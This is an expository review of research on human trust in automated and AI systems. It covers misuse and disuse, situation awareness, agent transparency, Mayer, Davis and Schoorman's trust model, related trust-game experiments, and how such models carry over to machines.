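# Trust and Transparency in Automated and AI Systems

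## Human-agent teams, trust and transparency: the basic terms

Researchers who study trust in automation examine why people rely on machines that advise them or act for them, and whether they do so at the right times. Most of this research belongs to human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, and it is much older than current AI. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later work builds on, traces the idea to Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who suggested in 1975 that trust might affect how people use automation much as it affects how they deal with each other. Researchers proposed transparency as a remedy for relying on machines at the wrong times. If a machine's display shows what the machine is doing, why, and with what expected result, its supervisors should be better able to judge when to rely on it.

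### One operator, several vehicles and a planner

In a typical laboratory task, one person at a screen manages a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a planning program recommends a first-choice and a second-choice plan, and the person decides which one the vehicles will carry out. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, had participants do this task for three blocks of eight missions. In three of every eight missions, the program's recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

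The planning program is an agent, meaning a software system or robot that perceives, plans, and recommends or acts with some independence. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes a range of agents, from simple ones such as thermostats to systems that learn from their surroundings. Learning systems are harder to supervise because nobody can fully predict what they will do.

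The operator is the person who supervises the agent and decides whether to follow its recommendations. The operator watches what the agent does, takes in reports and gives the next order, but does not steer. Researchers call this arrangement supervisory control. *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification* (2017), a thesis on uninhabited vehicles, describes such an operator as "on the loop" rather than "in the loop". The operator's job is to diagnose problems, judge recommendations and know when to reject them.

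How much the operator still has to do depends on the level of automation. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) sets out a well-known ten-level scale, which runs from the person making every decision and taking every action to the system doing everything and ignoring the person. The planner in the opening case is near the middle because it narrows the options and then waits for approval. One level higher, the system waits for a fixed time and then goes ahead unless the operator vetoes the action. Near the top, the system reports what it has done only when the operator asks, or not even then.

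Armed forces want such arrangements so that they can use fewer operators. But one person then has to keep track of several machines with different limits and replan as the mission changes. According to Bhaskara, the operator can lose track of the situation, rely too heavily on the system, or lose the skill to do the job without it.

Whether the operator and planner make up a "team" depends partly on which definition one prefers. Bhaskara treats human-agent teaming as another name for supervisory control. Others define it more narrowly. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, a 2023 scoping review, reserves the term for the most interdependent kind of collaboration, which also involves some social bond. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, also separate teaming from ordinary interaction with automation, and base its requirements on human teams. The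 opening case hardly meets that standard. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of three research programmes, calls the agent in it the "planner" and the human the "decider", and the two never work out a plan together. The looser sense is more useful here, so a human-agent team means any pairing of people and agents on a shared task, usually with a person who makes the final decision.

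### Two ways to go wrong

The operator can follow the planner when it is wrong, which researchers call misuse, or overrule it when it is right, which they call disuse. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used both terms broadly, with misuse meaning over-reliance on automation in general and disuse meaning neglect of it. They blamed disuse largely on false alarms. They also used the term automation abuse for cases where designers and managers automate a job without regard for the effect on human performance, which makes misuse and disuse more likely. Because experimenters need errors that are easier to count, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, define misuse as accepting incorrect advice and disuse as rejecting correct advice.

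Both errors happen outside the laboratory. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also describe paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, arrange the possibilities in a grid, which in simplified form looks like this:

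| | Operator follows the plan | Operator overrules the plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Plan is right** | Proper use | Disuse |
| **Plan is wrong** | Misuse | Correct rejection |

Proper use means following the agent when it is right, as when the planner recommends the fastest safe route and the operator sends the vehicles along it. Correct rejection means overruling the agent when it is wrong. For example, an operator who has read that the enemy holds a bridge sees that the recommended route crosses it and picks another. Chen and colleagues add a case in which the operator rightly overrules a bad plan but replaces it with another bad one.

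A study has to report proper use and correct rejection separately because an overall score can hide a failure to reject wrong recommendations. In the opening case, with eight missions and three wrong recommendations, an operator who accepted every first-choice plan would score five out of five on proper use and zero out of three on correct rejection. The overall score of five out of eight looks respectable, yet the operator would have contributed nothing. This matters for display design because, as Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) note in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, more transparent displays in some earlier experiments made people more willing to agree with the agent, so correct rejections stayed flat or fell.

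### Trust, reliance and complacency

Everything in the grid is behaviour. Acting on an agent's output is called reliance, whatever the attitude behind it. An operator who launches the planner's first-choice plan only because time is running out still relies on the planner.

The management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined trust in 1995 as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. Lee and See, who called this the most widely used definition in 2004, prefer to define trust as an attitude. Under both definitions, trust is a state of mind that comes before an act and does not guarantee it. An operator may trust the planner but not use it because switching it on takes more time or effort than the task allows. Operators may also use a planner they do not trust. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a 2025 study of when people comply with automated advice, found only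 a fairly low correlation between trust and compliance, and cites a meta-analysis in which the average correlation was far lower. One explanation it offers is that busy people may go along with the machine more often without trusting it any more than before.

Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the agent can do. An operator with calibrated trust in the planner expects a sound route on most missions, but becomes wary when the planner may not have used a new intelligence report. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's ability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They also point out that trust can be right on average and still be a poor guide. Trust has poor resolution, in their terms, if an operator is about as confident in a planner that is right 60 per cent of the time as in one that is right 95 per cent of the time. Trust can also be too coarse if it applies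 to the system as a whole when some functions work much better than others.

Some researchers infer the calibration of trust from behaviour. The 2018 review of the three programmes describes trust as best calibrated when operators comply with correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. This approach is convenient, but it measures reliance rather than trust. An operator who did not trust the planner at all could still get every decision right by redoing its work each time.

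Complacency means accepting an agent's output without the checking that the situation calls for. The operator in the opening case is complacent if they approve the first-choice plan without reading the intelligence report because they are busy with the camera feeds. According to Wright and colleagues, inexperience, high workload and a system that has so far been reliable all encourage complacency. Unlike misuse, complacency does not always lead to a bad outcome. If the planner is right five times in eight, an operator who never checks will usually approve the right plan, and each success makes the next check seem less worthwhile.

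### Situation awareness

An operator needs to know what is going on to check a plan. The standard account of this knowledge is human factors researcher Mica Endsley's definition of situation awareness, which has three steps: perceiving the relevant elements of the surroundings, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen to them in the near future. In the opening case, the operator perceives that one aircraft is low on fuel and that a storm has appeared on the map. The operator then understands that the storm lies across the aircraft's route and that the aircraft has no fuel for a detour, and projects that it will not reach the search area. Each step depends on the one before it, so an operator who missed the storm could not foresee the failure.

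A fair amount of evidence supports the idea. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US expert committee's review of research for military use, cites a meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance. Automation tends to reduce situation awareness. As the system takes over more of the work, the operator shifts from acting to monitoring, and then has to step back in at a critical moment with out-of-date knowledge of the situation. Intermediate levels of automation only partly solve this problem. Wright and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris in which an intermediate level improved people's perception of the situation but not their understanding of it.

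In a human-agent team, the operator needs this awareness of the agent as well as of the storm and the fuel. That means knowing the planner's goal, its reasoning, and the outcome it predicts. Chen and colleagues adapted Endsley's three steps to the information an agent's display should show, creating the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model.

### Three things called transparency

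Agent transparency, as Chen and colleagues use the term, is how far an interface lets the operator understand an agent's intent, reasoning, performance and expected results. A transparent planner would show the route it proposes, the reason it prefers a ground vehicle to an aircraft, and the odds that the vehicle arrives in time. Researchers disagree about whether agent transparency is a property of the display or a state of the operator's mind. Bhaskara, for instance, defines it as the operator's awareness of the agent's behaviour, reliability and intention. If transparency means that the operator understands, a crowded screen that nobody can read is not transparent, and the definition partly decides the result of any test of whether transparency helps. It is safer to treat transparency as a property of the display, and understanding as an effect that the display may or may not have.

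A different body of work, usually called explainability, concerns explaining a model's output to a user, for example telling a loan applicant which facts led a program to refuse the loan. The National Academies committee distinguishes transparency from explanation by time. A transparent display shows what the system is doing in real time, while an explanation gives the logic behind a result afterward. The committee thinks that in fast military work, people will decide mostly from the display, and explanations will mainly help them understand the system better for later occasions. The two overlap when the planner's reasons appear on the screen before the operator has chosen, because the reasons are then both part of the display and an explanation.

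Transparency can also mean disclosure, either of the fact that someone used AI or of how a company builds its systems. A newspaper that labels a machine-written article and a developer that publishes the sources of its training data are both transparent in this sense. The National Academies committee mentions organisational, process and data transparency among the word's meanings before it turns to what operators need. Such disclosure would not help the operator of the vehicles much, because the operator already knows that the planner is a machine and has to decide about the plan on the screen.

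Agent transparency is the main subject here. The three questions about it are whether it raises trust, whether it calibrates trust (so that people trust the agent as much as its abilities warrant), and whether it improves decisions.

Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. If the planner is poor, a display that exposes its weaknesses ought to lower the operator's trust in the planner, and the designers should count that as a success. Chen and colleagues, who argued for transparent interfaces, wrote that "it is not expected that trust will increase with transparency". Well-calibrated trust does not always lead to a good decision either, because an operator may rightly doubt a plan but have no time to find a better one.

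Experiments also show that transparency can affect trust and the quality of decisions differently. Gegoff and colleagues had 142 students choose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 120 missions, half of them with a recommendation from the system and half without. Displaying more information was associated with higher trust ratings, but it significantly improved the students' choices only when the system also gave a recommendation. In a similar task, with a recommender that was right 80 per cent of the time, Tatasciore and colleagues found that a more transparent display made people faster but no more accurate. However, when they pooled these results with their group's earlier experiments on the task, higher transparency improved accuracy and raised trust.

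## Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's model of trust and risk

The definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable comes from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a paper about people who work together that doesn't discuss machines. Mayer and colleagues wanted to explain why one particular person trusts another, and how that person then acts. This mattered in practice because American companies were handing work to self-directed teams that no supervisor could watch closely. The workforce was also becoming more diverse, so colleagues could rely less on a common background to get along. Mayer and colleagues cite researchers who regard contracts and controls as weak and often ineffective substitutes for trust.

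Mayer, Davis and Schoorman also criticized existing theory for confusing trust with its causes and effects. Risk caused the most confusion. Many scholars agreed that trust needs risk, but nobody had settled whether risk comes before trust, is the same thing as trust, or follows from it.

In the 1995 model, how much one person (the trustor) trusts another (the trustee) depends on the trustor's general readiness to trust people and on how able, well-meaning and principled the trustor believes the trustee to be. The trustor weighs this trust against the risk in the situation and either acts or holds back. If the trustor acts, the result changes the trustor's view of the trustee, and the process repeats with the new view.

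### The definition, clause by clause

The definition of trust starts with "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". Willingness is a state of mind, so a manager who would happily leave a subordinate in charge for a week trusts the subordinate even if the occasion never comes up and the manager risks nothing. Vulnerability means that the trustor has something important to lose. Mayer and colleagues describe it as their critical addition to the sociologist Diego Gambetta's definition. Without vulnerability, anyone who expected good behaviour from another person would count as trusting them, even with nothing at stake.

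The willingness to be vulnerable has to rest on an expectation that the other party "will perform a particular action" that matters to the trustor. Accepting vulnerability out of desperation is therefore not enough. Someone who hands their savings to a stranger because they have run out of options may not expect to see the money again. The definition also means that a question about whether someone trusts another party is incomplete unless it specifies what that party is trusted to do.

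Under the last clause of the definition, the trustor is willing to be vulnerable "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". A supervisor who can read all of an employee's email may still trust the employee, as long as that willingness does not depend on the access. If the supervisor would take an important client away from the employee on the day the access ended, the supervisor was relying on the access. Similarly, Mayer and colleagues treat monitoring as a lack of risk taking and advise researchers to score it in reverse.

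Mayer, Davis and Schoorman also require the trustee to be an identifiable party that the trustor sees as acting with volition. A farmer who plants a crop therefore takes a risk on the rain but does not trust it.

### Cooperation, confidence and predictability

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defend this definition largely by showing what goes wrong with looser ones. An employee may work smoothly with a colleague, knowing that a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm to the employee. The employee sees hardly any risk and is merely cooperating, though an onlooker would see trust. Cooperation can also look like trust when nothing important is at stake, or when the colleague's own interests plainly lead them to do what the employee wants.

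Gambetta's definition blurs this distinction because it equates trusting someone with thinking them likely enough to behave well that we would consider cooperating with them. Experimenters also blurred it by counting cooperative moves as a measure of trust in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. Players may cooperate in these games for reasons other than trust.

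Some game-theoretic models still equate trust with cooperation. *The evolution of trust as a cognitive shortcut in repeated interactions* (2025) criticizes this, as Mayer, Davis and Schoorman did, and instead defines a trusting player as one who stops checking what a partner did once the partner has cooperated often enough. This separates trust from cooperation and fits the clause about monitoring in Mayer and colleagues' definition rather well. But it also makes trust something the player does, which Mayer and colleagues would call a result of trust.

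Mayer, Davis and Schoorman take the distinction between trust and confidence from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann. Someone who leaves the house every morning without a weapon, and never thinks about it, has confidence. Trust involves considering the alternatives and choosing one, knowing that other people may let you down. It therefore requires the trustor to recognise the risk.

Under this distinction, trust can, oddly, end without anything going wrong between two people. An employee who once thought hard about showing unfinished work to a colleague may do it out of habit ten years later. On Luhmann's account, the employee has stopped trusting the colleague and become confident in them. The change would be hard to detect in a study, because the employee's behaviour is the same and a questionnaire about trust might remind them of the risk they had forgotten.

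The argument that predictability is not enough for trust is more convincing. Subordinates can predict that a boss will always "shoot the messenger", so they keep bad news to themselves. A colleague who grabs the larger share of every budget is also predictable, but nobody wants to be vulnerable to them. Several earlier scholars had defined trust as something close to expecting predictable behaviour.

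These cases prove that predictability is not enough for trust, but they do not prove that trust is possible without it. Predictability still has a place in Mayer and colleagues' model, because consistent past actions are one of the things that lead others to believe a person has integrity.

### Propensity, ability, benevolence and integrity

The model begins with the trustor's propensity to trust, a stable trait that makes some people trust more readily than others, whoever they are dealing with. Mayer and colleagues link differences in this trait to people's early experiences, personality and culture. At the extremes, some people repeatedly trust in situations where most would not, and others hardly trust anyone, whatever the circumstances.

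The psychologist Julian Rotter had already built a widely used questionnaire, with questions such as whether one should be cautious with strangers until they prove trustworthy. Rotter described it as a measure of trust, but in the 1995 model it measures propensity, because its questions are about people in general rather than a specific person. According to Proposition 1, the higher a person's propensity, the more they will trust someone they have no information about yet.

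A stable trait in the trustor cannot explain why that person trusts one colleague and not another. The model therefore also includes three factors of perceived trustworthiness, which describe how the trustor sees the trustee.

Ability is the set of skills that gives someone influence in a particular area, and it does not automatically carry over to other areas. For example, a brilliant analyst who has little skill at dealing with people may be easy to trust with the figures but wrong for a meeting with an important customer.

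Benevolence is how much the trustor believes the trustee wants to do them good, apart from any selfish profit motive. It implies that the trustee has some attachment to that particular trustor, so a generally kind person is not necessarily benevolent in this sense.

Integrity is the trustor's perception that the trustee keeps to a set of principles that the trustor finds acceptable. A person who strictly follows the principle of putting profit above everything else will not seem to have integrity unless the trustor accepts that principle.

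Proposition 2 joins the two sides: trust in someone depends on their perceived ability, benevolence and integrity, and on the trustor's propensity to trust.

Mayer and colleagues list the grounds of trust in 23 earlier accounts, some with a single factor and one with ten, and argue that ability, benevolence and integrity cover the factors in the longer lists. Of the ten factors listed by the management scholar John Butler, they put loyalty, openness, receptivity and availability under benevolence. Fairness, discreetness and keeping promises go under integrity, and competence goes under ability. They note in a footnote that Aristotle based a speaker's credibility on intelligence, character and goodwill, which is nearly the same list.

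This sorting rests on definitions, though, and the paper offers no new data to support it. Someone who thought fairness and consistency were quite different grounds for trust would find little in it to change their mind. The case for three factors is that they are few enough to study and seem to leave little out.

### Why a good mentor needs all three

The three factors can vary separately. The paper's longest example, in which an employee looks for a mentor to guide their career, shows what happens when one is missing.

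A suitable candidate has to know the profession, the company and its politics. This knowledge improves the employee's view of the candidate's ability to help, but it doesn't show whether the candidate would do so.

If the candidate has a reputation for dealing honourably and their actions match their words, the employee will see integrity. But integrity alone is also not enough, because an honest person who does not understand the company is not much use as a mentor.

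Mayer and colleagues think an employee might not confess a serious mistake even to a manager with excellent ability and a spotless reputation. The manager may have no particular attachment to the employee, and might, without being dishonest, use the confession in whatever way best served the company. A benevolent manager would be more inclined to shield the employee from the consequences.

Benevolence without ability is no better, and may be worse, because a kind mentor who does not know what to say to whom could damage the employee's career while trying to help. A perceived lack of any one factor can therefore undermine trust, even when the others seem strong.

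Mayer and colleagues imagine an able manager who shows little integrity in dealing with other people but is consistently generous to one favoured employee, even at others' expense. The employee has good reason to believe in the manager's goodwill, but also to wonder whether they will eventually be treated like the others. Mayer and colleagues leave the case open and suggest that the employee's propensity to trust may decide the outcome. Propensity therefore matters even when the trustor has evidence about the trustee, because it affects how much weight they give that evidence.

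Proposition 2 makes trust depend on the factors without specifying how they combine. To use invented numbers, the employee might rate a candidate 9 out of 10 for ability, 9 for integrity and 2 for benevolence. If trust follows the average, it is nearly 7 and the employee will probably confide in the candidate. If it follows the weakest factor, it is 2 and the employee will keep quiet. The mentor example suggests that trust follows the weakest factor, while the case of the favoured employee suggests that a weak factor lowers trust less than that. Mayer and colleagues ask how low a factor can fall before trust is lost, but leave the answer to later research.

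A newcomer can learn about a manager's integrity from other people or by watching from a distance, before the two have had much contact, but learning whether the manager cares about the newcomer takes direct dealings. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman therefore propose that integrity has its most noticeable effect on trust early in a relationship, before the trustor has useful information about benevolence (Proposition 3), and that the effect of perceived benevolence grows as the relationship develops (Proposition 4).

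### When trust leads to action

The next step in the model is the first that involves action. Mayer and colleagues call it risk taking in relationship, which means making oneself vulnerable to a particular trustee. A supervisor does this by letting an employee handle an important client account instead of handling it personally. An employee does it by neglecting part of the formal job to work on a project the boss cares about, and counting on the boss to remember this at the next appraisal.

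Proposition 5 of the model is that risk taking in relationship depends on both trust and the perceived risk of the act. Perceived risk is the trustor's view of the likely gains and losses in the situation, apart from anything to do with the particular trustee.

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman deliberately exclude the trustee from perceived risk, and their model would not work otherwise. If the supervisor's sense of the risk included doubts about the employee, those doubts would count twice, as low trust and as high risk. Keeping the two separate takes some effort in practice, because a supervisor who is asked how risky it would be to hand over the account will naturally think about who is getting it. A better question would be how much the firm stands to lose or gain on the account, and how easily it could go wrong whoever handled it.

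Mayer and colleagues go further than Proposition 5 and offer a decision rule. The trustor compares the level of trust with the perceived risk, and takes the risk if trust is higher but not if perceived risk is higher.

Suppose trust and perceived risk are both scored from 0 to 10, and a supervisor's trust in an employee is 6. The supervisor hands the employee an ordinary client account with a perceived risk of 4, because trust exceeds the risk. A month later, the firm's largest client needs a new contact. The supervisor might lose their own job if this client left, so the perceived risk is 8. That exceeds the supervisor's trust in the employee, which is still 6, so the supervisor deals with the client personally.

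The supervisor's opinion of the employee has not changed. An observer who saw only the two decisions might wrongly conclude that trust had collapsed within a month. A researcher who wants to infer trust from behaviour therefore has to know what was at stake.

### How results change trust

Proposition 6 is that the outcomes of risk taking lead the trustor to revise earlier views of the trustee's ability, benevolence and integrity. For example, a supervisor who lets an employee handle a client's account will think better of the employee if it goes well, and worse if the employee loses the client.

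Earlier researchers had suggested that good and bad outcomes change trust directly. In Mayer and colleagues' model, outcomes affect trust by changing how the trustor judges the three factors, so it matters how the trustor explains what happened. If the employee loses the client and the supervisor blames inexperience with large contracts, the supervisor may doubt the employee's ability in that kind of work but go on trusting the employee with smaller accounts. Deciding that the employee did not care could affect the supervisor's trust in nearly everything the two do together.

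Circumstances affect these judgements too. A middle manager who makes a decision at odds with earlier ones may seem unprincipled until staff learn that the order came from above. A mentor may seem less able because top management has changed its philosophy, even though the mentor's skills have not changed. Tight organisational controls can also make trustworthiness harder to judge, because colleagues may attribute an employee's good behaviour to constant supervision.

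The feedback loop can also keep trust low at the start of a relationship. A supervisor whose trust is below the perceived risk does not hand over the account, and so never sees how the employee would have handled it. Mayer and colleagues describe a version of this problem in which an employee does not know whether a new manager is benevolent and may have to be vulnerable first to find out, which takes something like blind faith. A high propensity to trust would help, as would starting with tasks where little can go wrong.

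Mayer and colleagues had not tested the feedback loop in 1995, and they called for others to do so. They also said that a full test of the model would have to measure the causes of trust, trust itself and its outcomes separately. Colquitt, Scott and LePine (2007) pooled 132 samples in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity* and found that trustworthiness and propensity still helped to predict behaviour after controlling for trust. This suggests that the three trustworthiness factors affect behaviour partly by routes other than trust.

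### Can trust and risk share a scale?

A weakness of the decision rule is that it compares trust with perceived risk, but the paper gives no common scale for them. The 6 and the 8 in the example are comparable only because the example assumes such a scale. A researcher would measure the supervisor's trust with questions about the employee and the perceived risk with questions about the account, so a 6 on one questionnaire would not necessarily equal a 6 on the other.

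Without a common scale for trust and risk, nobody can use the rule to predict whether the supervisor will hand over the account. If the supervisor does, we can only conclude afterwards that trust must have been higher than the risk. The rule is weak because it can fit any decision in this way.

Proposition 5 arguably claims only that action depends on trust and perceived risk, which researchers can test without comparing the two on a common scale. People who trust more should take the risk more often when the stakes are the same, and people with the same level of trust should take it less often when the stakes are higher. If there is a threshold, differences in trust should matter little when the risk is trivial or enormous, since nearly everyone will act in the first case and refuse in the second.

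Researchers could also derive the scale from the definition. If trust is a willingness to take risks with someone, its natural unit is the amount of risk the trustor would accept, and the supervisor's 6 means that she would take risks of up to 6 with this employee. Trust and risk can then be compared, but the rule comes close to the claim that people take the risks they are willing to take. It is informative only if researchers measure willingness beforehand, and by some means other than watching what people do.

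Economists have a more workable scale, probability. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, offered people a choice between a certain 10 dollars and a risky option that paid either 15 dollars or 8. In the trust game, another participant, the trustee, chose which amount the decision maker received. Trustees got 15 dollars if they were fair and 22 if they were not. Decision makers named the lowest probability of meeting a fair trustee at which they would take the risky option.

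For someone who cares only about the average payoff, the break-even chance *p* solves a simple equation:

15*p* + 8(1 − *p*) = 10, so *p* = 2/7, or about 29 per cent.

This threshold depends on the stakes. If the bad outcome paid nothing instead of 8 dollars, the break-even chance would rise to 10/15, or 67 per cent. Someone who thought that 60 per cent of trustees were fair would take the risk in the original game but refuse it in the harsher one, without changing their opinion of trustees. The supervisor's situation is the same, except that here the opinion and the threshold are both expressed as probabilities.

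In the trust game, the average decision maker demanded a 54 per cent chance of the good outcome. The average demand fell to 32 per cent when a draw of marbles replaced the trustee's decision and the payoffs to both people stayed the same. It was 37 per cent when the draw affected nobody else. Bohnet and Zeckhauser put the difference down to a dislike of betrayal, meaning that people mind losing 2 dollars more when another person's greed is the cause than when chance is. They admit that their data cannot exclude other explanations, such as a dislike of giving up control, but they think that other experiments favour betrayal.

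This supports the 1995 model in treating trust in a person as different from taking chances in general. But the common scale has a drawback. The decision maker now compares the threshold with a belief about how likely the trustee is to be fair, which is close to the definition of Gambetta's that Mayer and colleagues wanted to improve on.

There is also evidence that people do not make the comparison at all. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011), in *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, gave students 5 dollars to keep or pass to a trustee. The trustee would receive 20 dollars and either return 10 or keep everything. The students also decided whether to bet 5 dollars on a lottery with the same odds and prize. Some students heard that their chance of getting 10 dollars was 80 per cent, and others that it was 46 per cent.

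| Chance of getting 10 dollars | Bet on the lottery | Trusted the other person |
|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 77.5 per cent | 70.0 per cent |
| 46 per cent | 28.6 per cent | 54.3 per cent |

At 46 per cent the risky option is worth 4.60 dollars on average, so keeping the 5 dollars is the better deal. Most students kept the money in the lottery, but more than half still trusted in the trust game. With only 75 students in the comparison, the fall from 70 to 54 per cent in the trust game may be due to chance, but the odds clearly mattered more in the lottery. Fetchenhauer and Dunning think people facing a yes-or-no decision about a specific person are reluctant to show distrust, even anonymously. People who name their conditions in advance, as in the earlier experiment, do not feel this pressure.

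If that is right, some of the students took the risk out of something like politeness, without trusting the other person. Mayer and colleagues could accept this, since they had already argued that people may look trusting for other reasons. But the decision rule would be incomplete. A trustor may also weigh the awkwardness of refusing, so taking the risk does not prove that trust exceeded the perceived risk.

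### The model's limits and the 2007 revision

Mayer and colleagues acknowledged that their model has a narrow scope. It describes trust in one direction, from a specific trustor to a specific trustee, and does not explain how two people come to trust each other. It concerns relationships in organisations, and they warned that its propositions might not hold elsewhere. It does not cover trust in a whole social system, such as a legal or banking system.

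In 2007, Schoorman, Mayer and Davis revisited the model in the same journal and loosened some of these limits. They argued that it can also describe trust in, and by, groups and organisations. Some factors are easier to extend this way than others. A customer can judge whether a bank is competent and keeps its word, but will struggle to find out whether it wishes that particular customer well.

They also said that people judge someone's ability and integrity fairly quickly but take longer to judge benevolence, much as Propositions 3 and 4 imply. They used this to explain why benevolence and integrity had often been hard to tell apart in laboratory studies, where participants have usually only just met.

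The 2007 paper's most useful addition is its treatment of control systems as another way of managing risk, alongside trust. In the earlier example, the supervisor had a trust of 6 and the client had a perceived risk of 8. If the firm requires a director to approve every letter to the client, the perceived risk may fall to 5, below the supervisor's unchanged trust of 6, so the supervisor can now hand the client over. Similarly, when eBay promised dissatisfied buyers an immediate refund, it made buying less risky without improving anyone's opinion of the sellers.

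Controls can therefore make up the difference when risk exceeds trust, but very strong controls may stop trust from growing. They leave the trustor with little risk to take, and when the trustee behaves well, the trustor credits the controls rather than the trustee. The firm then has to keep the controls because it has never learned whether it could manage without them.

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman kept and defended their view that trust runs in one direction and need not be returned. A supervisor may trust a subordinate who does not trust the supervisor, and common theories of leadership are wrong when they treat trust as something the pair shares. Each person judges the other separately, often with unequal information, since supervisors usually know more about how their subordinates work than the other way round. A study of mutual trust therefore has to measure it in both directions.

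In 1995, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman called trust itself the most problematic part of their model to measure, because a questionnaire has to capture the trustor's willingness to be vulnerable, not their opinion of the trustee or what they actually did. The short scale from Mayer and Davis's 1999 field test had rather low internal consistency, meaning that people's answers to its items did not correlate strongly with one another. The 2007 paper offered a longer scale of seven items. In one of them, employees report whether they would speak freely to their supervisor about a problem that was partly their own fault.

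## Applying a model of trust between people to machines

Mayer and colleagues required a trustee who is "perceived to act and react with volition toward the trustor", which seems to exclude machines. In their example, a farmer takes a large risk on the rain but does not trust it, because the farmer is not vulnerable to anyone.

They anticipated the reply that the farmer trusts the system that produces weather forecasts. They answered that meteorologists do not control the weather, so the farmer's opinion of the forecasts only affects how risky planting seems. This overlooks that a farmer who plants early because of a forecast is vulnerable to careless forecasting, and that forecasters are people who could have taken more care. The farmer can surely trust the forecaster, even if not the rain. Software that gives advice does the forecaster's job, so the question is whether it can also be a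 trustee.

A machine is like the weather in some ways and like a colleague in others. A thermostat, like a cold front, has no goodwill towards the people in the room. But somebody built the thermostat to do something for people, and newer systems also answer requests in ordinary language.

Because the volition condition includes the word "perceived", someone who believes that a chatbot has intentions towards them meets it, even if the belief is false. Lee and See expected such beliefs to become more common as machines took on human characteristics such as speech. On this reading, the 1995 model applies to some users of a machine and not to others, so a researcher would have to ask each participant whether they think the machine has intentions towards them.

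### Muir's stages and Lee and See's definition

Engineering psychologists have applied theories of trust between people to machines. In papers published in 1987 and 1994, Bonnie Muir borrowed an account of how trust grows between romantic partners. In that account, trust begins with predictability, when one partner can anticipate what the other will do. Dependability comes next, as consistent behaviour starts to look like a character trait. The last stage is faith, a general judgement that the other person can be relied on. Muir expected operators' trust in a machine to go through the same stages.

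Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, tested these ideas in two experiments with a simulated industrial process. Operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even if it didn't affect the system's overall performance. *Revisiting Trust in Machines*, a later re-examination of the work, points out that Muir and Moray had predicted trust would grow in stages from predictability to faith, but their results suggested the opposite order.

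Lee and See attribute the reversal to a written description that told the operators what the automation was for, which gave them a reason for faith before they had seen it do anything. They conclude that predictability, dependability and faith correspond to different kinds of information about a machine, which people can receive in any order. This differs from the 1995 model, in which a newcomer has to deal directly with a manager to learn whether the manager is benevolent. With a machine, a label, usually written by the manufacturer, can create the impression of good intentions on the first day.

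Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They drop the requirement that the agent have volition, so it can be a person or a machine, as long as it acts on the world on the trustor's behalf. Under this definition, the farmer can trust an automatic irrigation controller but still cannot trust the rain, because rain does not fall on anyone's behalf.

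They describe the grounds for such trust under three headings that Lee and Moray had introduced in 1992. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliably it has achieved the operator's goals so far. Process is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers made it, and whether people are using it as the designers intended. Lee and See match each of these to a factor of trustworthiness in the 1995 model:

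| Factor in the 1995 model | Basis of trust in automation | What the farmer might ask about the irrigation controller |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance | Has it kept the soil moist so far? |
| Integrity | Process | Does its way of measuring moisture work in clay? |
| Benevolence | Purpose | Did the makers design it for a farm like this? |

### Where the match breaks down

Ability and performance match well, but performance also includes reliability. Both papers classify the grounds for trust listed by the management scholar Aneil Mishra, one of which is reliability. In the 1995 model, Mayer and colleagues treat unreliability as damage to a person's perceived integrity, while Lee and See put reliability under performance. Both choices make sense for their subjects, because a colleague who keeps missing deadlines may not take promises seriously, whereas a controller that keeps breaking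 down simply performs badly. "Ability" in a study of machines may therefore include part of what "integrity" covers in a study of people.

Process is a weaker match for integrity. A person of integrity keeps to acceptable principles even when breaking them would bring some benefit, but an irrigation controller has nothing to gain from watering the wrong field. Lee and See say that operators will tend to trust automation if they can understand its algorithms and if the algorithms seem capable of achieving the operators' goals. The second condition is close to a judgement of ability, based on the mechanism instead of the results.

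The model fits machines least well where it matches purpose to benevolence, as Lee and See acknowledge. They call loyalty, benevolence and shared values the most central elements of trust between people, and concede that automation has no intentions of its own. They answer that a machine embodies its designers' intentions, but this helps only if those intentions are good for the user. A gambler at a slot machine is using it exactly as its designers intended, so the machine rates highly on purpose even though it is not benevolent.

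Lee and See also slightly changed the meaning of benevolence. In the 1995 model, benevolence excluded selfish profit motives, but Lee and See describe it as the extent to which the trustee's motives align with the trustor's. A company that earns more when its customers do well has aligned motives in this sense, even if it doesn't care about them.

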